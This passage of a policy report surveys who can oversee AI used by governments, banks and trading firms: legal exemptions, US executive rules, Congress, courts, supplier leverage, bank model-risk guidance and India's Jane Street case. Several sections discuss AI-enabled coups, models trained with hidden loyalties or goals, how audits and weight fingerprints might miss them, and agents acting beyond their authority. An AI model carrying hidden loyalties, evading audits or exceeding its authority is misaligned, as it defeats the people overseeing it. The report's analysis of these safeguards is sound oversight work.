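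MedSec needed human specialists to examine one manufacturer's products. A fund with a model like Mythos could examine hundreds of companies and bet against the ones with the worst flaws. Trading on honest research is generally legal in the United States, but breaking into a company's servers is not, and a fund under pressure to beat its rivals might do it anyway. JPMorgan would risk far too much by breaking in. A small fund would risk less, and if it tuned an open model on its own chips, no developer could monitor how it used the model.

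### Lending to AI companies and owning them

Banks have a lot of money tied up in AI. According to Mint, the Fed found that the largest US banks had close to $1 trillion in exposure to big technology firms, data-centre developers, the vehicles that finance computing, and utilities, though that sum includes plenty of lending unrelated to AI. Seven large technology companies had also taken on more than $2 trillion in guarantees and contract commitments by mid-2026, and nearly $1 trillion in leases that had not yet begun. Some of the money returns to the company that invested it, as when a chipmaker invests in a small AI company that uses the cash to buy the chipmaker's chips.

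The FSB warned in November that this borrowing could lead to defaults if AI earns less than expected, according to 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026). Lenders have some power over borrowers because loan contracts often limit further borrowing or require a minimum amount of cash, and they let the lender seize whatever secures the loan. In 2023 CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion from lenders led by Magnetar and Blackstone, with Nvidia chips as security. If it had defaulted, the lenders could have taken the chips, but they would not have acquired a model or the engineers to build one.

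Owning shares gives a firm little control either. Jane Street invested $1 billion in CoreWeave and got about 9 million of its roughly half a billion shares. According to Verdict, these were Class A shares, which carry one vote each, while the founders' Class B shares carry ten. CoreWeave also doesn't decide how the customers who rent its computers train their models.

In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency businesses, which included the trading firm Alameda Research, invested $500 million in the frontier AI developer Anthropic and ended up with about 8 per cent of it in non-voting shares. The group collapsed in a fraud scandal that November, and its administrators sold the stake in 2024 to buyers including Jane Street.

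Investors without votes can still have influence. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, investors who had no seat on the board pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. His staff's threat to leave mattered at least as much, but a company that will soon need more money has to listen to its investors.

Debt also affects safety even when bankers make no demands. A developer that pauses training to fix a dangerous model still has to pay for its data centres. The more it has borrowed, the more each week of delay costs, and the harder it is to pause.

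### Does finance have a reason to build general AI?

The evidence so far mostly supports the common expectation that banks and trading firms will stick to narrow, profitable models. Jane Street told Verdict that it needs computing power for "research in global financial markets", which means large models trained on "noisy data". A CoreWeave executive said that Jane Street "operates like a frontier lab", but he was praising a customer that had just agreed to spend $6 billion.

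Secrecy is another reason to expect trading firms to build narrow models, since a price forecast loses value as more people use it. General models make money by having many users, so a trading firm that built a good one would have to sell it to recover the cost. It would soon be running an AI company, as High-Flyer was when it set up DeepSeek. High-Flyer was an exception, driven by its owner's ambition rather than a business case.

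Most financial firms get general AI by buying it. In a Cambridge survey cited in Reuters' *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026), 52 per cent of financial-sector respondents were using AI agents, more than half of them only in trials. Competition also drives adoption. In its October report, the FSB mostly recommends tighter control, but it also tells firms to consider the risks of not adopting AI, "such as reduced competitiveness", according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

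The case for narrow models would weaken if general models became the best traders. A firm would then want a better general model than its rivals had, and the formula for informed traders implies that it would lose most of the benefit if it shared that model. It would therefore have a reason to train a frontier model in secret. No developer has that reason today, because developers need customers. GPT-5.5 traded competitively in Tran and Yu's experiment, which is weak evidence that general models can trade sensibly without special training. But their market had one asset and simple rules, and a model that does well there may still lose money on a real exchange.

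## Who can check a government's AI?

A bank answers to state-appointed supervisors. When the state has powerful AI, any check has to come from another branch of government, a supplier or a foreign country. AI laws are little help to them, because the best-known laws exempt most military and intelligence work.

### What AI laws leave out

The EU's AI Act applies to public bodies as well as companies, so a welfare office that uses AI to assess claims may have to follow it. But *Article 2* excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies regardless of who does the work, so it also covers a private contractor that runs surveillance software for an intelligence service. In *Recital 24*, lawmakers justified the exclusion on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that public international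 law already governs defence.

The EU AI Act exempts only systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) explains that the Act applies if the police use the same system for law enforcement. A company that sells to both armies and police forces would have to build a separate version for each or make one that complies.

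The limits of national security are hard to define. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a threat to national security must be serious and either present or foreseeable, while threats to public security are general and permanent. A border agency could plausibly claim to be dealing with either kind of threat. The court also held that the national-security exception in EU law covers only what a state does without private companies. The member states wrote the AI Act's exemption to cover companies anyway, so a future ruling might narrow the exemption. Data-protection law still applies when an intelligence service gets personal data from a phone company.

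The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale or into use. A company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe keeps its duties when an army becomes a customer, because the military exclusion covers AI systems, while the duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP fall on whoever puts the model on the market. A defence ministry that trained such a model only for its own use would probably have no duties under the Act.

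The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has opened its own AI treaty for signature. A country need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security, but those activities must still comply with international law and respect the country's "democratic institutions and processes". The treaty excludes national defence without these conditions. The European Commission (2025) attributes this exclusion to the organisation's founding statute, which keeps it out of defence.

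Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national-security clause a "blanket exemption". That is a little too strong, since the clause has a condition that an intelligence service would break by using AI to undermine an election. But no court enforces the treaty, and it may not take effect for years. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists 21 signatories, including the United States and Britain, but only the EU has ratified. To take effect, the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member countries.

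Older human-rights law may protect people better. The European Convention on Human Rights has no general exclusion for national security, and people can sue their governments under it at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

### Rules the executive writes for itself

In the United States, the checks on military and intelligence AI mostly predate AI. The table applies the three tests of oversight to each.

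| Check | See the system | Stop it | Punish misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon and White House rules | Yes, from inside | Yes, but the same officials can change the rules | Yes, through military discipline |
| Congress | Partly, through reports and closed briefings | Yes, by law or by refusing money | By removing officials, which takes two-thirds of the Senate |
| Inspectors general | Usually | No | No, but they can refer crimes to prosecutors |
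| Ordinary courts | Only if somebody can sue | Yes | Yes |
| Surveillance court | Mostly what the government discloses | Yes, for surveillance | Rarely |
| Supplier | Rarely on classified networks | Future versions only | No |

Internal rules are the most detailed of these, but they are not outside checks. The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012, and the Biden administration revised it in 2023. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The directive doesn't ban these weapons, but it requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

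Depending on the definition, a weapon may not count as autonomous if a machine proposes 200 targets and a tired operator approves each one in a few seconds. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues that the Pentagon should update its definitions because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

In his January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth wrote that the risk of moving too slowly outweighs the risk of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose goals don't quite match its users' goals. He wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release. He also gave officials power to waive requirements that no statute imposes, which could include safety rules that exist only in a directive.

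In June 2026 Trump replaced the rules for national-security AI that President Joe Biden had issued in October 2024. Biden's framework banned some uses, listed others that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum safety practices, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Agencies could not waive the bans. One ban forbade them to remove humans from decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*. The American Civil Liberties Union complained that even under Biden's rules, agencies would largely police themselves.

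The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) has no such list. It forbids using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", which largely repeats existing law. The public text doesn't mention nuclear weapons, though Trump also ordered a classified annex. Commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance. EPIC, a privacy group, notes that the memorandum refers to the privacy of American citizens, while the Constitution also protects foreigners living in the country.

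The new policy is stricter in some ways. Agencies must test AI before they use it and review their guidance every year, and the National Security Agency must help write standard test methods. Vinh Nguyen, a former AI chief at that agency, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that the policy is meant to combine speed with safeguards. But he thinks the Anthropic dispute left open who decides which uses are lawful. For now the executive branch makes that decision first, and the memorandum gives nobody a right to enforce its terms in court.

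Trump gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09. According to the Small Wars Journal (2026), the new version might relax the rules for non-lethal and low-risk systems and keep a human in control of lethal ones. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that it is meant to make up for a purchasing system that can't keep pace with technology. A commander whose job is to get such weapons into service quickly has little reason to send one back for more tests.

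Some internal rules are easier to check. Since September, Pentagon staff have had to review and approve any change that AI makes to security-critical or safety-critical software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams must also record which models and significant datasets they used. It is much easier for an inspector to check whether a team kept that record than whether human judgment was "appropriate".

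### Congress and its money

Congress can see more of the military's AI than the public can. Laws passed since 2023 require the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, and to report each year on the ones it approves. The intelligence committees get classified briefings, though the president may limit notice of the most sensitive covert operations to eight members of Congress.

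Congress's strongest power is over money, because the executive may not spend what Congress has not approved. In 2003 Congress cut off funding for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search public and private records for signs of terrorism. That ended the project, but journalists later reported that parts of it had continued at the National Security Agency under other names.

Control of the budget is a weaker check on AI than on ships or aircraft. A frontier training run would be hard to hide in a budget, but tuning an open model costs very little, and even the Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth only about 0.01 per cent of the department's spending over the same period. Presidents also move money between purposes, as in the October 2025 government shutdown, when the Pentagon paid troops from funds meant for research.

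Congress knows less about what the executive arranges informally with AI companies. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers criticised the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy in August while the White House worked with companies on secret safety measures. Bills to improve reporting focus on developers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require them to send the Commerce Department confidential reports on catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fist, Khan and colleagues describe the bill in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* and warn against creating a regulator that somebody could misuse. The bill's reports would help officials oversee companies, but Congress would learn little from them about what the officials themselves do with AI.

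The party that controls either chamber of Congress can call hearings, demand documents and refuse to fund a programme, all without the president's agreement. But the president can veto any bill Congress passes.

### Inspectors general and auditors

An inspector general is an official inside an agency who investigates waste and abuse and reports to both the agency's head and Congress. Inspectors usually have security clearances and a right to the agency's records, so they can examine systems that outsiders don't know exist.

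Inspectors general can uncover serious problems. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. Judges on the surveillance court had approved all four applications without knowing about the errors and omissions.

But an inspector can't order an agency to stop. The defence secretary can also block an inquiry to protect national security, though Congress must hear about it within 30 days. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors, including the Pentagon's. A judge ruled that September that he had broken the law by not giving Congress notice and reasons, but she did not reinstate them because he could give notice and dismiss them again.

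The Government Accountability Office found most of the Pentagon's responsible-AI posts vacant. Its head serves a 15-year term and only Congress can remove him, which gives the office some protection from the president. But it can't stop a programme, and it has had more trouble getting information from intelligence agencies than from other departments.

### Courts, open and secret

Courts can stop a government and punish it, but only if somebody brings a case. Anthropic could sue because it knew what the Pentagon had done to it, but someone whom a secret AI system put on a watch list might never find out. In 2013 the Supreme Court voted five to four to dismiss a challenge to foreign-intelligence surveillance because the lawyers and journalists who brought it couldn't show that the government was likely to intercept their communications. The government can also ask a judge to exclude evidence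 as a state secret, which sometimes ends the case.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court partly solves this problem, since the government has to go to it even if no one has sued. The chief justice chooses its 11 judges from other federal courts. It meets in secret and usually hears only the government's lawyers, though since 2015 it has been able to appoint outside experts to argue against them. For surveillance of foreigners abroad, it generally approves the agencies' procedures once a year rather than approving each target.

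In 2011 the court learned that the National Security Agency had been collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year. The judge ruled that the agency's procedures were unconstitutional, and the agency changed them. He also complained that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major collection programme. The court could stop the agency only after the agency had accurately disclosed what it was doing.

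The court oversees only surveillance, so it has no say over autonomous weapons or an AI system that drafts a president's legal strategy. Congress also wrote the law around collecting, searching and keeping messages, so a judge would have to work out how it applies to a model trained on those messages.

### When a supplier refuses

A company can refuse to sell a model, or refuse to remove its limits, without waiting for a court. But Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude or switch it off, and the company faced retaliation when it held to its terms.

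The June memorandum weakens this check further. Agencies must make sure that no company can disable a system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's approval. They must also end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the policy, unless they grant a waiver of up to a year. Officials report those waivers to two White House advisers, but the memorandum does not require them to tell Congress.

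The ban on remote shutdown is reasonable because soldiers can't rely on a system that a company might turn off during a battle. The approval rule also makes it harder for a company to hide a secret loyalty in an update. But under these rules, a supplier that discovers serious abuse can do little about a model it has already delivered. It can still bargain over what the contract allows before delivery. Nand Mulchandani, a former technology chief at the CIA, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum guides the officials who negotiate but that "it depends on the contract you write".

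### Britain and China

Britain requires a judge's approval for more kinds of surveillance than the United States does. Under a 2016 law, a minister signs a warrant to intercept someone's messages, and a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, must normally approve it before it takes effect. In urgent cases the warrant takes effect first, and the commissioner reviews it within three working days. The commissioners' office also inspects the agencies and publishes a yearly report. A separate tribunal hears complaints from people who suspect but cannot prove that the agencies have spied on them, which removes the obstacle that ended the American case in 2013.

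The system has exposed and stopped some abuses. In 2023 the tribunal ruled that MI5, the domestic security service, had unlawfully kept people's data for years. Europe's human-rights court found in 2021 that Britain's earlier rules on bulk interception violated the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because no independent body had to authorise the interception.

Britain changed these rules in 2024 because its intelligence agencies said the old warrants made it too slow to use large public datasets to train models. The new law created a lighter procedure for data in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. Commissioners still approve categories of such data, but not each dataset within a category. The commissioners have no general power over the armed forces' AI, so Britain has no equivalent check on weapons.

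In China the Communist Party controls both the government and the bodies that would have to check it. The constitution puts the party in charge of the state, the national legislature almost never rejects a government proposal, and the country's chief judge publicly condemned the idea of judicial independence in 2017. The army answers to a commission that Xi Jinping chairs. China's 2023 rules on generative AI exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, which leaves out much of the state's own use.

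In October 2025 China's Communist Party expelled nine senior military officers, including one of the two vice-chairmen of the Central Military Commission. This kind of discipline can restrain a general who might use military AI against the leadership, but not a leader who uses the AI himself.

### Checks from abroad

After Trump met Xi in September 2026, the White House announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides planned another exchange by November, according to Axios and Reuters. Such a channel could prevent a war if, for example, one country's agents attacked the other's power grid without instructions. It doesn't allow either country to inspect the other's models.

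Earlier contacts between the United States and China are a reason to expect little from talks on AI. American and Chinese officials held one formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and no second round followed under Biden. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither could verify the other's promise. China has also refused to talk when relations were bad. Its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

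Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a UN treaty on conventional weapons, where decisions need consensus, so one objector can block a new agreement. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, with Russia among those against, but the Assembly's resolutions aren't binding. The treaty's members have given themselves until their review conference in November 2026 to report on possible rules.

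Some definitions would make a ban on autonomous weapons nearly useless. In 2018 China proposed that a weapon should count as unacceptable only if, among other features, it could not be switched off and could change its own behaviour in ways people did not expect. Few armies would want such a weapon. A country could support a ban defined this way and still build machines that choose their own targets.

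Even a strong agreement might not protect citizens from their own government. The UN treaty covers armed conflicts, including civil wars, but excludes riots and sporadic violence. A leader who used drones to clear protesters might argue that the protest was a riot. Foreign governments worry mainly about accidents and attacks across borders, and seldom risk much over how another state treats its own people.

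### What the proposed safeguards would and would not stop

Forethought recommends several defences against an AI-enabled coup. They would work best in combination, because each leaves some ways around it.

Forethought wants governments to buy critical military AI from more than one company. If one company's robots have a hidden loyalty or a flaw that hackers can use, the other companies' robots can resist them. But this protection depends on how many units a coup needs. Suppose each supplier has an independent 5 per cent chance of delivering systems that secretly serve a plotter, and four suppliers each equip a quarter of the army.

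| | Chance that enough units are compromised if a coup needs a quarter of the army | If it needs half |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 5% | 5% |
| Four suppliers | 19% | 1.4% |

If four suppliers each provide a quarter of an army's AI, a plotter has four chances to compromise a quarter of the army, which raises the risk if a quarter is enough. If he needs half, two suppliers must fail and both must serve the same plotter, which puts the risk below 1.4 per cent. Some past coups needed only a few battalions, so an army would have to keep each supplier's share small and let systems from different companies monitor one another.

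The Pentagon already buys from several companies, mainly so that no single supplier can gain too much leverage over it. Having several suppliers doesn't protect against systems that openly obey one leader. If a president orders every supplier's robots to surround the legislature and all of them follow the chain of command, it doesn't matter how many companies built them. Forethought suggests a separate rule that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup, which is hard to reconcile with a constitution that makes the president commander-in-chief.

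**Audits for hidden loyalties.** In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model with a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could use the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed. Forethought therefore wants independent auditors to see a model's internals, its training data and, ideally, the code and its full change history. The experiment was easier than a real audit would be, because the teams knew there was something to find and the model was not built to evade them.

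An audit covers only the version of a model that the auditors examined. Forethought recommends taking a digital fingerprint of the weights after training and checking it regularly, which would reveal whether someone had changed them. But if the Pentagon tunes a model on classified data, the weights change for a legitimate reason, and auditors with security clearances would have to examine it again. If those auditors work for the same leader who wants the model's loyalty hidden, the audit offers little protection. An audit also wouldn't stop a leader who publicly demands loyalty.

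Developers could train models to refuse illegal orders, such as orders to help with a coup, as they already train them to refuse some hacking requests. This is the only safeguard on the list that could work at the moment an order is given. It would restore some of the protection lost when machines replace soldiers who might have refused.

The main difficulty is deciding who interprets the law. In 2002, US Justice Department lawyers wrote a secret opinion that defined torture so narrowly that it treated brutal interrogation methods as legal. The department withdrew it two years later. A model that followed the government's official view of the law would have obeyed orders to assist with those methods until then, but one that relied on its own reading might refuse lawful orders in a war. A workable compromise would be for the model to refuse a short list of acts that no plausible reading of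 the law allows, such as detaining legislators to prevent a vote.

Forethought also notes that some steps towards a coup are legal, and that a request may look harmless on its own when only the pattern over many sessions reveals the plan. It recommends that developers log how people use their models and review the patterns afterwards, and that AI systems alert outsiders when somebody asks for help with a coup. Anyone with the weights could try to train the refusals away, so refusals also need the audits and fingerprints as backup. The June memorandum requires AI to follow the law, so it does not clearly rule out such refusals, but it also aims to stop companies from preventing military use. A supplier would need a contract that sets out which rule takes precedence.

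Legislators and independent auditors could have AI as capable as the executive's. Congress could use it to search thousands of pages of contracts, look for loopholes in a proposed emergency law, or test a military model before paying for it. Forethought would give access to members of all major parties, so that the president's allies could not keep the system to themselves.

Giving legislators the same AI models as the executive would reduce the danger from exclusive access. For most abilities this would be cheap, because the models are already on sale. Sharing abilities such as weapons design would be riskier, since foreign spies could target each extra user. Legislators would also need the relevant records, because even a strong model can't find an abuse in files it never receives, and the executive controls most classified files. A legislature whose majority supports the leader may not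 look for abuses.

Forethought admits that a leader determined to seize power could remove many of these protections, but argues that some would be hard for one person to remove and that leaders may never try if no clear opportunity appears. Rules that a president can cancel with a signature are the easiest to remove, such as Biden's national-security framework, which lasted 19 months.

Nguyen wants Congress to put the weapons rules, the testing requirements and the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into the annual defence and intelligence bills. A later president would then have to persuade Congress to repeal them or break the law openly. Trump could veto such a bill, but when he vetoed the annual defence bill in December 2020, both chambers overrode him within ten days by the required two-thirds majorities.

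## Who can check a bank's or trading firm's AI?

Bank supervisors have powers over banks that no inspector general has over the Pentagon. They can read a bank's files, order it to stop an activity, fine it and remove its managers. In 2018 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond about $1.95 trillion in assets until it repaired its risk management, and kept the cap in place for seven years. Trading firms and hedge funds face no comparable supervision, although the largest trading firms have enough chips to train a model well beyond GPT-4.

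### How a bank checks a model

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks relied on complex models that underestimated how many investments could go bad at once. An opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, traces today's rules to that failure. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk management, usually known as SR 11-7. Under the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), a bank was expected to work like this:

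1. **Inventory.** The bank lists every model that it uses, is developing or has recently retired. Each entry gives the model's purpose, its inputs, any restrictions on its use and the people responsible for it.
2. **Development.** The developers write down what the model is for, test it under ordinary and extreme conditions, and document it well enough for a stranger to understand.
3. **Independent validation.** People who didn't build the model, don't use it and have no stake in the result examine its theory and data. They compare its forecasts with what happened, and review it at least once a year.
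4. **Limits.** If the validators find serious flaws, the bank rejects the model or allows it only under tight constraints. Risk staff can restrict a model even when the traders who use it object.
5. **Reporting.** Senior managers regularly tell the board about significant risks from single models and from all of them together. Internal auditors check that everyone has followed the process.

The guidance calls this "effective challenge". Critics need the skill to find a fault, a reason to look for it and enough standing to get it fixed. A skilled validator whose bonus depends on the trading desk's profits has an incentive to overlook faults.

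Validation can be quite exact. Suppose a model forecasts that a trading desk will lose more than $10 million on 1 per cent of days. Over 250 trading days, that should happen two or three times. If the model is correct and one day's losses don't affect the next day's, the chance of ten or more such days is about 1 in 4,000, so validators who see ten can safely conclude that the model is wrong.

Much of what a chatbot does has no such outcome to compare it with. Validation also checks whether a model does its job, while a test for a dangerous capability looks for other things the model could do. The 2011 guidance didn't tell banks to look for abilities they didn't plan to use.

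### Generative AI falls outside the new guidance

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the old title and most of the steps but is less demanding. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it no longer calls for an annual review or mentions a bank's board of directors. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act if poor management of models breaks a law or makes the bank unsafe.

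The new guidance also leaves out generative AI and AI agents. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that they are "novel and rapidly evolving" and promises a formal request for public comment on how banks use them. Revolut's fraud model, which doesn't generate text or act on its own, would probably be covered if an American bank used it, but a bank's chatbot would not.

The exclusion removed less oversight than it seems to. The 2011 definition of a model required a numerical output, so a chatbot that drafts letters never fitted it well, and regulators asked only that banks control such tools rigorously. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell says banks must still manage the risks of generative AI under their general duties. But general duties are harder for an examiner to check than a list of steps. Michelle Bowman, who leads supervision at the Federal Reserve, has called for a review of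 whether existing guidance is "fit for the future", according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

Supervisors have also made it harder for their own examiners to criticise banks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked supervisors to reverse those policies because they could slow the response to AI threats. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC is asking how to distinguish careless adoption from controlled experiments in its technology examinations, and that it doesn't want to deter banks from trying new tools.

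### What examiners ask about AI

By June, without waiting for new guidance, examiners were asking banks to map their use of AI in lending and sanctions checks and to show whether they had "kill switches", according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. In October they were asking about Chinese-developed models and how a bank would stop an agent that exceeded its authority. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) adds that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from an attack. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, but the OCC's later publications address many of the same topics.

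On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for generative AI and agents that uses the administration's new name for AI. It has 16 components, ranging from permitted uses to internal audit, and creates no new requirements. According to a footnote, the agency used AI to help prepare the document and a human approved it. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* reports that examiners may look at whether a bank can suspend an agent, reconstruct what it did and reverse the damage, and whether the bank would know if a supplier started running agents on its systems.

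The OCC suggests sorting AI systems into four tiers based on how much harm a failure could cause and how freely the system acts. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes the top tier as systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or finances. The bottom tier covers tools that people fully control and that handle no sensitive data. In the OCC's example, a simple program that can send payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with drafting.

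This makes sense for protecting customers' money. But it could put a bank's frontier model in the lowest tier because only a few researchers use it, even if the model could break into other companies' servers. Examiners can consider misuse as well as failure, so a careful one might still ask about hacking.

The OCC's framework doesn't apply to most American banks, because state agencies supervise about 79 per cent of them, including many small ones. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the states' umbrella group published its own questions and risk tiers in September.

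### Britain and the European Union

Britain's equivalent is SS1/23, a supervisory statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. It took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks allowed to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Its five principles follow much the same steps as SR 11-7. Unlike SR 11-7, it covers models whose output is not a number, so it can apply to a chatbot, and it makes a named senior manager responsible.

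That responsibility can be personal. In 2023 the authority fined the former chief information officer of TSB, a British bank, £81,620 for not properly supervising a supplier before a disastrous computer migration. The risk of such a fine gives executives a reason to ask how an AI supplier's model works.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) regulates financial firms' relationships with their technology suppliers. It has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and many fund managers. A firm must keep a register of its technology contracts, report serious incidents within hours, and test its systems. Contracts for important services must let the firm and its regulators inspect the supplier, and the firm must have a plan for leaving that supplier. The US order that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 shows why a European bank would need such a plan.

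DORA also lets EU authorities supervise technology companies on which finance depends heavily. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. The authorities can inspect a listed company, make recommendations and fine it for refusing to cooperate. As a last resort, national regulators can tell banks to stop using the company's services. The law aims to keep financial services running, so an inspector would want to know whether a model might fail or become unavailable, but would have little reason to test whether it could design a weapon.

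The EU's AI Act treats scoring people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, but exempts fraud detection. Lenders and their suppliers will have to control data quality, keep logs, and let a person oversee the system, and a bank must assess the effect on people's rights before using one. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but a law that took effect that July postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, a European borrower rejected by an algorithm has to rely on older consumer and data-protection law.

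### Trading firms answer for their orders

If a trading firm fails, its owners bear most of the loss, so regulators concentrate on what it does to the market.

In the United States, a broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls to block orders that exceed set limits or look like mistakes. In 2013 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, fined Knight Capital $12 million for inadequate controls after its 2012 trading loss. US regulators can also trace almost every stock order to the firm that placed it. These rules don't require a firm to list its models, have outsiders validate them or tell anyone what it is training.

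American regulators have tried to inspect trading firms more closely. In 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures markets, proposed that algorithmic traders keep their source code ready for officials to inspect without a subpoena. Firms objected that a leak could destroy their business, and the commission withdrew the proposal in 2020. Officials would have learned little about a neural network from code alone, because its behaviour depends on its weights. In 2024 the SEC tried to make the most active trading firms and hedge funds register as dealers, which would have subjected them to capital rules and inspections, but a federal court in Texas struck the rule down that November.

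Hedge funds file confidential reports with the SEC on their assets and borrowing. The reports help officials spot a fund that could damage its lenders, but training a large language model might change little in them except the fund's expenses.

European rules go further. A firm that trades by algorithm in the EU must notify its regulator, test its algorithms, review them every year and be able to cancel all its orders at once. The regulator can demand a description of the firm's trading strategies. But the cancellation requirement covers only orders, so a model that had stopped trading could continue its other activities.

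### India's case against Jane Street

A market regulator can still act quickly and forcefully when it objects to a firm's trades. On 3 July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) barred Jane Street from the Indian securities market without first giving it a hearing. SEBI accused the firm of manipulating the Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares, and of making unlawful gains of 48.43 billion rupees, or about $565 million.

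The alleged method relied on options, contracts whose value depends on the level of the index. According to Mint's *SAT to pass order in Jane Street ‘manipulation’ case on 21 October*, SEBI claims that Jane Street bought shares and futures to hold the index up while it built large positions in options that would gain if the index fell. By SEBI's account, on 17 January 2024 the firm later sold what it had bought, losing about 0.6 billion rupees on shares and futures and making about 7.3 billion on options.

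Jane Street denies manipulation and calls its trades ordinary index arbitrage, which means buying an index where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. It also argues that bank shares sometimes moved against its positions, which would be odd if it was pushing their prices (Tiwari, *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing*). SEBI's best reply is that, by its calculation, the options position that day was more than seven times as large as the purchases of shares and futures, far more than an arbitrageur would need to balance the two sides. Two earlier reviews, one by the stock exchange and one by SEBI's own surveillance department, reportedly found no proof of manipulation.

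SEBI lifted the ban on 18 July 2025, after Jane Street put the disputed sum, about 1.4 per cent of its trading revenue for the year, into an escrow account. The firm then appealed to the Securities Appellate Tribunal for more of the regulator's evidence, including order records that identify the other traders. SEBI replied that it had already handed over more than 10 gigabytes of data, and the other traders didn't matter because it hadn't alleged collusion with them. The tribunal reserved its decision on 21 October 2026, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal*, and no ruling has been reported since. The appeal concerns access to documents, so a ruling would not settle whether Jane Street manipulated the index.

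SEBI could see Jane Street's orders, keep the firm out of the market for two weeks and get hold of the money. It also told the tribunal that Jane Street should explain its trades. If a neural network had chosen a firm's trades, the firm might be unable to give reasons that a regulator would accept, and the regulator could then treat the lack of an explanation as evidence. The dispute has not required SEBI to examine any AI model, and SEBI would have had no reason to investigate a firm that had broken no market rule.

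### A hidden model of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

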